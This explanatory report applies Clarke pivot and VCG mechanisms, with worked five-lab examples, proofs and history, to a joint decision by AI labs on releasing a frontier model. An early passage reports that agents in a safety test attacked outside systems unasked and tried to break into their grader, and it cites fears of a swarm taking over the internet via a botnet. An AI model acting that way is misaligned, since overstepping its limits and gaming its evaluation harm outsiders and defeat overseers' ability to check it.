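# Clarke pivot and VCG mechanisms for a joint decision on releasing a frontier AI model

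## The joint release decision as a public project

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a procedure for making a group decision when members want different things. Each participant reports what a proposal is worth to it in money. The procedure picks the outcome with the highest reported total and sets payments so that no participant gains by misreporting on its own. The economist Edward Clarke published the best-known version in 1971, which economists call the pivotal mechanism or the Clarke pivot. They usually illustrate it with a bridge or a row of streetlights that a whole town will share. The same reasoning applies when several competing AI companies, or labs, must decide together whether one of them releases a frontier model, which is a model about as capable as the best in existence or more capable.

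### Why one lab's release concerns the others

The most obvious effect of a release is commercial. Customers move to the better model, while companies that sell chips to its developer or build products on top of it may gain. A release can also put outsiders in danger. Earlier in 2026, during a safety test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asks every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

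The agents escaped during a test, so withholding the model from the public would not have stopped them. A joint decision about release therefore addresses only part of the danger. But the political consequences extended beyond OpenAI. By mid-September, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. Such a ban would also apply to labs that had no part in the incident.

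If each lab decides alone, a harmful model can be released even when every lab means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and named it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several actors share an aim, any one of them can act alone, and each acts if it estimates that acting will do more good than harm. Their estimates contain errors, so the most optimistic actor decides for everybody, and with more actors the highest estimate tends to be further above the truth. Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would be a mistake, and that each of five labs has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lab releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Real labs read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors overlap and the chance is lower, though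 it stays above 10 percent unless they all err together. Giving every lab a veto reverses the bias, because the most pessimistic lab then decides and good releases are blocked. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise each actor to defer to what the group would choose, but that leaves open how to find out what the group would choose. Labs are also competitors, so even one that judges the danger perfectly has no commercial reason to count its rivals' losses.

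### One outcome that binds everyone

Economists use the term public project for a single yes-or-no outcome that binds every member of a group and that each member values differently. Here the outcomes are "go", in which the developer releases the model, and "hold", in which it does not release it for now. A lab's net value is how much go is worth to it in money compared with hold, and is negative if release hurts the lab. Net value depends on how long the hold lasts. If it lasts six months, the developer's net value is what six months of delay would cost it, which may be far less than the model's lifetime earnings.

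A transfer is a payment that the procedure makes to a participant or takes from it. Write vᵢ for the net value of lab i and pᵢ for what lab i pays, with pᵢ negative when the lab receives money. The standard model assumes that a lab's payoff is value minus payment:

- under go, the payoff is vᵢ − pᵢ;
- under hold, it is −pᵢ.

On this assumption, which economists call quasi-linear utility, the net values of different labs can be added together, and the labs as a group do better under go exactly when v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ is above zero. Transfers among them only redistribute the gain. The assumption is convenient, but it treats a billion dollars as worth the same to a company with a vast advertising business and to a start-up that would have to borrow it. It also supposes that each lab can make the payments the procedure requires.

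A second assumption, private values, is that each lab's net value depends only on what that lab knows. This is reasonable enough for lost sales, because a lab knows its own order book and a rival's figures would not change its estimate much. It is doubtful for danger, because the developer has usually tested the model more than anyone else, and a rival that saw the results might sharply revise its own estimate. The simplest mechanisms still need private values, so this report keeps the assumption until it covers shared risk information separately.

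Finally, a procedure is truthful, or strategyproof, if each participant does at least as well by reporting honestly as by reporting anything else, whatever the others report. The last condition makes this a demanding standard, but it also means that a lab does not need to guess what its rivals will report or whether they are honest.

### Five labs and their numbers

In an example with five labs, A to E, lab A has built the model and wants to release it. The labs' net values for release, in billions of dollars, are +9, −4, −3, +1 and −1. The table shows one way each value could break down into a commercial effect and the lab's own share of the risk.

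| Lab | Commercial effect | Own share of the risk | Net value of go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the developer) | +11 | −2 | +9 |
| B | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| D | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| E | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +9 | −7 | +2 |

B sells a close substitute for A's model and would lose customers. C would lose fewer, but it may run a large cloud business that a wave of automated attacks would hit hard. D might rent computing power to A and so profit from A's success. E has no competing product, and its only stake is that a bad accident anywhere would damage its systems or lead to new restrictions on it. The risk column lists expected losses (the size of a loss times its probability), so an entry of −1 could mean a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion.

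About $4 billion of A's commercial gain could be business that B and C lose. That gain and loss cancel in the total, as they should, because the money only moves between labs. The +2 total covers only the five labs, so it leaves out the customers who would get a better model and the people an accident would hurt.

If A decides alone, it releases the model. The other four labs lose a total of 7, but A would release even if they lost 70. In this case releasing is better for the five labs together, but only by a thin margin, and a small change in any of the numbers could reverse that. To choose correctly, the group therefore needs to know the numbers, which only the labs have.

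### Why adding up the reports fails

The obvious procedure is to ask each lab for its net value, add up the answers, and release the model if the total is above zero, without charging anyone. If the labs report honestly, the total is +2 and the model is released.

B, however, loses $4 billion if that happens. The other four reports sum to +6, so B can switch the outcome to hold by reporting −7 instead of −4, which brings the total to −1. B then avoids the loss without paying anything. C could do the same with −6, and E with −4. If A expects this, it reports +20. The exaggeration has no natural limit, because a lab never loses by moving its report further toward the outcome it wants. The other labs could not easily detect the lie, since the true figure depends on confidential sales forecasts and the lab's own judgement of the danger.

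A cap on reports does not help. Suppose no lab may report more than 10 in either direction. A and D report +10, while B, C and E report −10. The total is −10, so the model is not released, although release was worth $2 billion more to the group than holding. The procedure has become a majority vote, and the reports no longer show how much each lab stood to gain or lose.

Payments can encourage honest reports, but the most obvious payment scheme also fails. Under this scheme, if the model is released, each lab that reported a gain pays that amount, and each lab that reported a loss receives that amount. This gives A a reason to understate its gain. If the others are honest, A can report 7.5, still get the release with a total of +0.5, and keep $1.5 billion. D can report zero, and the model is still released if A is honest. If A and D both understate their gains in this way, the total is −0.5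 and the model is not released, even though both wanted it to be. B has a reason to claim a loss of 5 and keep the excess compensation.

The payments went wrong because a lab's report set the price it paid. A better rule would let the report change the outcome but set the price from what the others reported. Clarke's pivot tax does this by charging a lab the net loss that its report causes the others, which is zero if the report does not change the outcome.

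### Where joint decisions stand in late 2026

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme for labs to act together on dangerous models. Evaluators first test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops deploying it and similar models, and pauses work on them. Other developers are told of the result and pause similar work too. The developer then analyses the capability and puts safeguards in place. Work resumes only once the models meet set safety thresholds. In the scheme's four versions, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement with each other, under contracts with a single shared auditor, or because the law requires it.

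This comes closer to a public project than anything the labs have since adopted, because one trigger binds everybody. But the trigger is a test result and does not depend on the labs' gains and losses. A failed test is harder to exaggerate than a claimed loss of $7 billion, but relying on tests makes the scheme depend on where the danger threshold is set, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. They want it high because a pause is so intrusive, but low enough to catch every dangerous model. They also expect some developers to skip the tests, because testing takes time and developers have an incentive to deploy quickly, and they count antitrust law among the main obstacles.

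Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 renewed the industry's attention to slowing down together. He proposes "pacing", in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders confirm that they do. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with employee-like access to a lab. Anthropic committed itself only to this step. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

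Berkowitz recounts that the other lab leaders answered within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace voluntarily, and said that otherwise the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The lab leaders have not yet agreed on a rule for pacing. Two months later Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still complained that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

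The most concrete joint plan is for a standards body. In July Hassabis called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on the idea. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they intend to start it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its tentative name and says it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. As of late September the companies had not said what enforcement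 powers it would have.

They also had not settled who belongs. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer account by 李 on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, adds that the first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models. That is a serious gap for a public project. In the five-lab example, leaving out B and C would give a total of +9 instead of +2. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, the head of the Canadian lab Cohere has already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

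On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The four layers cover how each company supervises its own models and don't give any company a say in another's release.

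In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI systems can build their own successors, and set rules for pacing the frontier in general. He still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

None of these arrangements uses the transfers that a VCG mechanism needs, or even has labs report what a release would be worth to them. Hassabis does expect industry to provide most of the funding for a testing body, though. Alaga and Schuett mention contractual liability for developers that break a binding promise to run tests, and fines if the law comes to require the tests. In a passage of the November essay that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei insists that AI companies stay liable for harm they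 cause through lack of reasonable care. These are membership costs, penalties and damages, and none of them depends on what a lab says about its own stake in a release.

So a lab can still exaggerate without penalty, which is the suspicion behind the autumn's quarrels. Sacks and the head of Cohere both suspect the leading labs of using talk of danger to obtain rules that suit them, much as B writes −7 when its true figure is −4. An outsider who sees only the −7 cannot tell whether B is exaggerating. Sacks's dare in effect demanded that the labs give something up before anyone believes them.

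## Computing the decision and the pivot taxes

Clarke's procedure asks each lab for one number. It also needs an operator whom all the labs trust with the numbers and the money, such as an accounting firm. The operator works in four steps:

1. Each lab sends the operator a sealed report of its net value of go.
2. The operator adds up the reports. The outcome is go if the sum is above zero, and hold if it is not.
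3. The operator takes each lab in turn, leaves out its report and adds up the others.
4. If the outcome would have been different without a lab, that lab is pivotal and pays a tax equal to the sum of the others' reports, ignoring any minus sign. The other labs pay nothing.

A pivotal lab's tax is the net loss its participation causes the others, according to their own reports. Here is the calculation for the five-lab example, with honest reports in billions of dollars.

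| Lab | Report | Sum of the other reports | Outcome without this lab | Tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −7 | hold | 7 | +2 |
| B | −4 | +6 | go | 0 | −4 |
| C | −3 | +5 | go | 0 | −3 |
| D | +1 | +1 | go | 0 | +1 |
| E | −1 | +3 | go | 0 | −1 |

The sum of all five reports is +2, so A releases the model. Without A the sum would be −7 and the model would be held, so A pays 7 and keeps 2 of its gain of 9. Nobody else is pivotal.

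Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, describe the rule as an offer in which each participant can accept the others' choice for free or change it by paying an amount equal to the others' net loss. A can change hold to go for 7, which is worthwhile because it gains 9. B would have to pay 6 to change go to hold, which would save it only 4. C would have to pay 5 to avoid a loss of 3, and E would have to pay 3 to avoid a loss of 1. Unlike in the failed payment schemes, a lab's own report does not affect its price.

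The operator keeps A's 7 instead of passing it to B, C and E, who lose 8 between them. Tideman and Tullock concede that people with large losses may seem to deserve compensation, but if the procedure paid it, anyone who expected to lose would exaggerate the loss. A participant's only right under the rule is an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". Tideman and Tullock admit that a majority could use the rule to turn somebody's house into a park, and they expect groups to limit in advance which proposals are admissible. Labs would presumably want such limits too, such as a ban on proposals that one of them hand over its model. Because the operator keeps the 7, the labs together end up 5 worse off than under hold, unless somebody finds a safe way to return the money.

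### When B exaggerates, and when the answer is hold

Without taxes, B could block the release for free by reporting −7 instead of −4. If B does this under Clarke's rule, the sum still falls to −1 and the outcome is hold. But the other four reports sum to +6, so B is pivotal and pays a tax of 6 to avoid a loss of 4. B would have been 2 better off reporting honestly.

B's lie also makes C pivotal. With B at −7, the sum without C is +2, so C pays 2. C reported honestly and still comes out ahead, because it avoids a loss of 3. E avoids its loss of 1 and pays nothing. B has in effect secured a hold for the other opponents of release at its own expense, which suggests why the opponents might prefer to misreport jointly.

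Opponents of a release can also owe a tax when everyone reports honestly. Suppose go is worth only 6 to A. The sum is then −1 and the outcome is hold. Without B the sum would be +3, and without C it would be +2, so B pays 3 and C pays 2. A loses its launch and receives nothing. B and C are better off than under a release, but they pay billions even though the model was not released. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) lists this as a drawback of the mechanism, because people may find it unacceptable to pay for a project that does not go ahead.

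Sometimes nobody pays a pivot tax. If D gained 9 from the release, as A does, the total would be +10, and it would stay above zero if either A or D alone were left out. Neither would be pivotal, so each would gain 9 untaxed while B, C and E lost a combined 8.

### The Groves payment and Clarke's free term

Write rᵢ for the report of lab i and Sᵢ for the sum of the other labs' reports. Let x be 1 if the outcome is go and 0 if it is hold. A Groves mechanism chooses go exactly when rᵢ + Sᵢ is above zero, and lab i pays

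pᵢ = hᵢ − Sᵢx.

The product Sᵢx is the value that the other labs report for the chosen outcome. Lab i receives that amount, or pays it if it is negative. The free term hᵢ may be any amount that the operator can calculate without lab i's report.

The simplest choice is to set every hᵢ to zero. In the example, A then pays 7, while B receives 6, C receives 5, D receives 1 and E receives 3. The labs would report honestly, but the operator would take in 7 and pay out 15, so somebody would have to finance the missing 8.

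Clarke's choice is hᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ), the highest total that the other labs could get by deciding on their own. They would choose go and get Sᵢ if Sᵢ is positive, and otherwise choose hold and get zero. The payment then takes one of four values.

| | Outcome is go | Outcome is hold |
|---|---|---|
| Others' sum Sᵢ is above zero | 0 | Sᵢ |
| Others' sum Sᵢ is zero or below | −Sᵢ | 0 |

None of these taxes is negative, so the operator never needs outside money. Under the rule in step 4, labs whose reports do not change the outcome pay nothing. A designer could add a fixed membership fee to every hᵢ without changing any lab's incentive to report honestly, provided the labs have already agreed to take part.

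Developers often have more than two options. Each lab then reports a value for every option relative to hold, and the operator picks the option with the highest total. A lab's tax is the highest total the others could have reached without it, minus their total for the chosen option. Suppose A could also offer the model only to vetted customers.

| Lab | Full release | Vetted customers only | Tax |
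|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | +5.5 | 2 |
| B | −4 | −2 | 0.5 |
| C | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| D | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| E | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +2 | +3.5 | 3 |

The restricted release wins because it has the highest total value, 3.5. Without A, the other four would choose hold and get zero, but the restricted release gives them −2, so A pays 2. Without B, the others would choose a full release worth 6 to them, but the restricted release gives them 5.5, so B pays 0.5. C pays 0.5 for the same reason. Both sides therefore pay for the compromise, A for moving the group away from hold, and B and C for moving it away from full release.

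Adding values also avoids the cycles that can arise under majority voting. Tideman and Tullock give an example in which three voters rank three options so that a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each option loses to another by majority vote, but the dollar totals always produce a winner or a tie.

### Why honesty is the best report

Suppose a lab's true net value is v and the other reports, honest or not, sum to S. The lab can bring about either go or hold by choosing its report, and only two cases need checking.

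If S is above zero, the others would choose go. The lab can accept that and pay no tax, for a payoff of v. Or it can report a figure low enough to force hold and pay a tax of S, for a payoff of −S. It prefers go when v is greater than −S, that is, when v + S is above zero.

If S is zero or below, the others would choose hold. The lab can accept hold, pay no tax and get zero, or it can force go and pay a tax of −S, which leaves it with v + S. It again prefers go when v + S is above zero.

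So in both cases the lab prefers "go" exactly when v + S is above zero, and an honest report produces "go" under the same condition. If v + S is zero, the two outcomes are equally good for the lab. The lab does not need to know S, because the operator makes the comparison. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the result in much the same way, but they warn that the mechanism is not very transparent and that it takes time or experience to be persuaded. Experiments have since tested how many people understand this.

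A shorter argument covers every Groves mechanism. Subtract the Groves payment from the lab's true value and its payoff is

vᵢx − pᵢ = (vᵢ + Sᵢ)x − hᵢ.

The lab cannot influence Sᵢ or hᵢ, so its report affects only x. Its payoff is highest if x is 1 when vᵢ + Sᵢ is positive and 0 when it is negative, and an honest report makes the operator choose x this way. The same reasoning applies with more than two options. Apart from the fixed hᵢ, the lab's payoff is its own true value for the chosen option plus the value the others report for it, and an honest report makes the operator choose the option with the largest sum. Even an entirely selfish lab has reason to report honestly, because the payment makes the others' reported gains and losses part of its own income.

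### False reports that cost nothing

The proof shows that no report beats an honest one, but many false reports do equally well. A gets the release at a price of 7 with any report above 7, whether 8 or 800. B gets the same result with any report above −6. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2018), in *Sequential mechanism design*, prove that in every VCG mechanism a false report that doesn't change the decision doesn't change the participant's payoff either.

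Still, a lab that does not know the other reports takes a risk by lying. If B reports −5 instead of −4 and the other reports sum to S = 4.5, B forces a hold and pays 4.5 to avoid a loss of 4. Any false figure leaves the lab worse off when −S lies between that figure and the true one. Because a lie never leaves the lab better off, game theorists call honesty a weakly dominant strategy.

This weakness matters more among competitors than among neighbours voting on streetlights. Suppose B learns that the other four reports sum to +6 and reports −5.9 instead of its true value of −4. The model is still released, B still pays nothing, and its payoff is still −4, but A's tax rises from 7 to 8.9, which takes almost all of A's gain. A lab that benefits when a rival has less money to spend would have a reason to do this. The proof does not rule it out, because the proof counts only a lab's own value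 and payment. Keeping the reports sealed partly protects against this, because if B misjudges the others' sum and reports too low a number, it pays more for a hold than the hold is worth to it.

When participants announce their values in turn, each knowing the earlier announcements, there may be dominant strategies besides honesty. Apt and Estévez-Fernández look for ones that lower everybody's taxes. In the five-lab example, B could similarly lower A's tax by reporting +4. The reports other than A's would then sum to +1, so A would no longer be pivotal and would pay nothing, and B would be no worse off. A might well reward B for such a report, so the reports need to be sealed and the labs kept from bargaining privately over them.

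A lab may also not bother to find out its true value. Tideman and Tullock observe that voters who expect not to be decisive have little reason to study the question. Each of five labs has more reason to study it than a voter in a large electorate, but E's report would have to fall to −3 to change the decision. If E is sure that its loss is between 0.5 and 1.5, it gains nothing by paying for a careful risk study.

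### What the proof assumes

The proof uses five assumptions:

- Private values: each lab's net value depends only on what that lab itself knows.
- Value in money: a lab's payoff is its value minus its payment, and it does not care what rivals pay.
- Ability to pay: every lab can pay its tax, however large, when the operator asks for it.
- No side deals: labs do not coordinate their reports or pay each other for them.
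- A binding outcome: the developer follows the decision, and every pivotal lab really pays.

The second assumption is least convincing when wealth is very unequal, although the arithmetic still looks neutral. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine two rich people who each value a project at 100 and 99 poor people who each value it at −1. The project would hurt the poor badly, but their valuations are small because they have little money to offer. The total is +101, so the project goes ahead. Removing one rich person would still leave a total of +1, so neither is pivotal and neither pays a tax. A wealthy lab could outweigh several small ones in the same way.

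A binding outcome is hard to guarantee for a frontier model, because a group that chooses to hold needs a way to stop a release. If A could ignore a hold, it would have no reason to pay 7 for permission.

### From Vickrey to the Clarke tax

The idea came from several people working on different problems. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey took up the economist Abba Lerner's suggestion that a state agency might correct imperfect markets through what he called "counterspeculation". Lerner had not made clear how this would work. According to Tideman and Tullock, Vickrey showed that people would reveal their true supply and demand for a private good if each received the net gain their report brought to everyone else in the market. He saw that such payments would run a deficit, and he did not discuss public goods.

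Vickrey also analysed the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This payment is the pivot tax for the sale of a single object, because the winner deprives the second-highest bidder of the object and pays what that bidder said it was worth.

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, asked how much of a public good a community should buy. His scheme first assigns everyone a share of the cost. Each person then reports how much they would pay for each additional unit, and the community buys units until the sum of these amounts no longer covers the cost. Each person's bill has a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part is their assigned share of the cost of the quantity the community would have bought if that person had accepted the share and reported nothing. The variable part covers the difference between this quantity and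 the actual one. For each extra unit, the person pays whatever part of the cost the others' reported values do not cover. If their report reduces the quantity, they normally get a rebate. Since nobody can change their own fixed part, only the variable part affects what they report, and their benefit minus this part is greatest when they report truthfully.

Clarke discussed the choice between separate options in a second paper in 1972. Tideman and Tullock found that discussion cryptic. They blamed the small impact of his work partly on his difficult style and partly on an idea that almost any welfare economist would find counterintuitive. The University of Chicago had rejected his doctoral thesis on the method because leading economists believed the result was impossible, but it gave him the degree in 1978.

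Unaware of Clarke's work, Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, reached the same principle by modelling a company. Its head office divides a scarce resource among several semi-independent units, relying on their managers' reports. Each unit knows things about its own business that the head office does not, so a manager can gain by sending false information. Groves lets each unit keep its own profit, adds the profits that the head office expects the other units to make given all the reports, and deducts a fixed charge, which he compares to a franchise price. The head office can calculate these payments without knowing whether any report is true.

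Ordinary profit-sharing would also align the managers' interests, but a manager would earn less when a colleague made a bad decision. Under Groves's scheme, each manager's pay depends on colleagues' reports but not on how well those colleagues carry out their own decisions. Groves had to assume that the units' circumstances are statistically independent. Otherwise, a manager could learn more than the head from a message that another manager sent through the head. The assumption would not hold for labs that test similar models for similar dangers.

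Groves showed only that honesty is best for each manager if the others are honest too. In 1975, he and Martin Loeb proved that honesty is best whatever the others report, provided everyone can report their preferences in full.

Tideman and Tullock turned this into the simple yes-or-no procedure in 1976 and called the charge a "Clarke tax". In their example, one voter would pay $30 for option A, a second would pay $40 for A, and a third would pay $60 for option B. A wins 70 to 60. Without the first voter, B would have won 60 to 40, so that voter pays $20. By the same calculation, the second voter pays $30 and the third pays nothing.

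They had large electorates in mind. They estimated that if all citizens of the United States used Clarke's original scheme to vote on the annual federal budget, the taxes would total about $2,000, because each person's report would change the budget only very slightly. With only a handful of labs, the taxes can be large. In the five-lab example, one participant pays $7 billion in a decision that is worth $2 billion to the group.

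Later opinion was less favorable. Lalley and Weyl conclude in *Quadratic Voting* that experience and Vickrey's own warnings suggested his exact scheme was usually impractical.

### Why another formula will not help

For a yes-or-no choice, a short argument shows that a designer who dislikes these taxes has little room to change them without losing honest reports or the best decision.

When the other labs' reports are fixed with sum Sᵢ, any two reports from lab i that lead to the same outcome must cost it the same, or it would always send the cheaper one. The lab therefore faces just two prices, one for go and one for hold. The decision is best for the group only if the outcome is go whenever the lab's value is above −Sᵢ and hold whenever it is below. A lab whose value is slightly above −Sᵢ must therefore prefer go, and one whose value is slightly below must prefer hold, so the price of go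 minus the price of hold must equal −Sᵢ. If hᵢ is the price of hold, which can depend only on the other labs' reports, lab i pays the Groves payment pᵢ = hᵢ − Sᵢx, where x is 1 for go and 0 for hold.

In the example, A's tax must therefore be exactly 7 higher under go than under hold. If the difference were 8 and A gained 7.5 from the release, A would report a lower value to stop a release that would leave the group 0.5 better off. If the difference were 6 and A gained 6.5, A would exaggerate its value to get a release that would leave the group 0.5 worse off.

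Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that if participants may have any preferences at all, only Groves mechanisms both make honesty a dominant strategy and always choose the option with the highest total value. This left open whether other mechanisms might do both when preferences are restricted. A designer often knows that certain values are impossible. For example, nobody expects one lab to lose a trillion dollars from one release.

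Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the result still holds if the possible preferences are smoothly connected, meaning that any of them can change gradually into any other without leaving the permitted set. A range of numbers meets this condition, so the Groves mechanisms are still the only ones even if everyone knows that each lab's net value lies between −10 and +10, or that D cannot lose from a release.

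The result can fail when the true values are discrete. Suppose A's net value can only be 0 or +9, and the other reports sum to −7. A will then report honestly at any extra price for go between 0 and 9, so the designer does not have to charge 7. Requiring labs to round their reports to the nearest billion does not create this exception, because their actual gains and losses stay the same. The rounding can also lead to the wrong decision when the totals are close.

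The designer can still choose the free term, hᵢ. It can charge a lab a fee or give it a rebate, provided the amount depends only on what the other labs report, and so shift some of the burden from one lab to another. Holmström regarded his theorem as bad news because it means anyone who insists on honesty as a dominant strategy must accept the defects of Groves's scheme, above all transfers that need not sum to zero.

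The alternative is to give up one of the two requirements. Majority voting needs no payments and keeps labs honest, because a lab never gains by voting against the outcome it prefers. But it ignores how much each lab gains or loses, and in the five-lab example it would block the release, just as the cap on reports did. Holmström points to another option, which Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet developed in the 1970s. They required only that honesty be each participant's best choice on average, given its beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest too. This weaker requirement avoids some of the defects, but a lab must again consider its rivals before deciding what to report.

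## Counting harm to outsiders and losses no lab could pay

A VCG mechanism maximises a total that leaves out harm to anyone who sends no report, however large that harm is. In the five-lab example, A would release the model even if the expected cost to everyone outside the five labs were $200 billion.

Frontier models probably cause large harms to outsiders. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a model that makes cyberattacks easier, where most of the harm falls on the victims and the developer does not fully count it when deciding on release and access. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses how far to deploy a capable AI system and how much to spend on defending it. The firm maximises its profit π. A planner who also cared about outsiders would maximise π − e·p·L, where p is the chance of a breach, L is the loss, and e reflects how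 much of the loss outsiders bear. The planner never deploys more than the firm does. A regulator that controls deployment but not defence has to rely more on cutting deployment. A group that votes only on release is in much the same position, because it cannot choose how carefully A guards the model afterwards.

### Adding a public term

The simplest remedy is to add a fixed amount K, the public term, to the labs' total. The outcome is then go only if

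r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + K > 0.

An outside body, such as a government agency, sets K before the labs report. K should include what customers gain beyond the price they pay, so it can be positive. Suppose this gain is negligible and outsiders face a 0.4 percent chance of losing $1 trillion. Their expected loss is $4 billion, so K is −4. The labs' reports still sum to +2, but the total is now −2 and the outcome is hold. To compute each lab's tax, the operator adds K to the sum of the other labs' reports.

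| Lab | Report | Other reports plus K | Outcome without this lab | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −11 | hold | 0 |
| B | −4 | +2 | go | 2 |
| C | −3 | +1 | go | 1 |
| D | +1 | −3 | hold | 0 |
| E | −1 | −1 | hold | 0 |

Each lab still does best by reporting its true value, because no lab's report affects K. If release were worth 14 to A instead of 9, the total would be +3 and A would pay 11, with 7 for the other labs' losses and 4 for the outsiders' losses.

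With A at 9, however, the cautious labs, B and C, pay and A does not, which seems backwards because B and C helped protect the public. But the public term has already cut B's payment for a hold from 6 to 2, and with K at −6 or lower nobody would pay for a hold. The remaining 2 is what the release would still have been worth to everyone other than B, including outsiders. B's motives are also mostly commercial, since 3 of its loss of 4 is lost sales. C has a stronger complaint, because 2 of its loss of 3 is risk.

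The government cannot simply refund B's tax, because B has an incentive to report honestly only if it pays 2 more under hold than under go. If the operator charged B nothing under hold, it would have to pay B 2 under go, and someone would have to fund that payment. Getting honest reports from B therefore requires either charging B when the model is held back or paying B when it is released.

### Who sets the term

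The decision now depends on the chance of the trillion-dollar loss, which nobody can measure well. If that chance were 0.1 percent instead of 0.4 percent, K would be −1 and A would release the model. Experts could easily disagree by more than that.

The labs would also have good reason to lobby over K. Once K is above −2, each billion that A adds to it cuts A's tax by a billion, until K reaches 7 and A pays nothing. B and C would push K down, since moving it from −4 to −6 would save them 3 billion between them. The pivot tax discourages a lab from exaggerating its own losses, but not from exaggerating the public's. Part of the dispute over who is using safety claims for commercial advantage would therefore shift from the labs' reports to the public term.

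A setter that keeps the tax revenue has a financial interest in its choice of K. In the example, the taxes raise 7 when K is zero and 3 when K is −4, but almost 10 when K is just above −2, because A then pays nearly 9 and D nearly 1. A setter that wanted revenue would try to make the decision as close as possible. It would need to guess the reports to do this, so it should publish K before it can learn them, and it should not keep the revenue.

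The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be an awkward choice of setter because its founders would be voting. A government is more independent of the labs, but it may want a national lead in AI or early use of the model. Pivato (2011), in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, leaves taxes that correct for harm to outsiders to technocrats, because he cannot separate the people such a tax affects from the people who would vote on it. This argument supports an expert body but leaves open how to keep the experts independent.

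The agency could instead take part as a sixth participant, report −4 and pay its own pivot tax, which would be 2 here. Listokin makes a similar case for organisations in *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves “Pivotal Mechanism” as an Alternative to Voting for Organizational Control*. Because the mechanism accounts for how much each party stands to lose, an organisation can give control rights to more of its stakeholders and so limit the controlling group's ability to exploit the others. But the tax deters the agency from exaggerating only if the agency bears the cost. If taxpayers refill its budget every year, it can exaggerate as freely as a lab could under the scheme without taxes.

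### Weights and Roberts's theorem

A designer can also count some labs' reports more heavily than others. The operator multiplies each report rᵢ by a weight kᵢ and chooses go if

k₁r₁ + k₂r₂ + … + kₙrₙ + K > 0.

A pivotal lab pays |S + K| / w, where S is the weighted sum of the other labs' reports, K is the public term, and w is the lab's own weight. Economists call rules of this form affine maximisers. Ordinary VCG is the special case with equal weights and no public term.

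E might stand in for the public, since its only stake is the risk of an accident. If E has a weight of 4, the other labs have a weight of 1 and K is zero, the total is 9 − 4 − 3 + 1 − 4 = −1, and the outcome is hold. Without E the total would be +3, so E pays 3/4 to avoid a loss of 1. The operator divides the 3 by 4 because each dollar E reports changes the total by four dollars. Weighting E this way is a clumsy substitute for a public term because E's losses would match the public's only by chance. If E later launched a rival product, its lost sales would also count four times.

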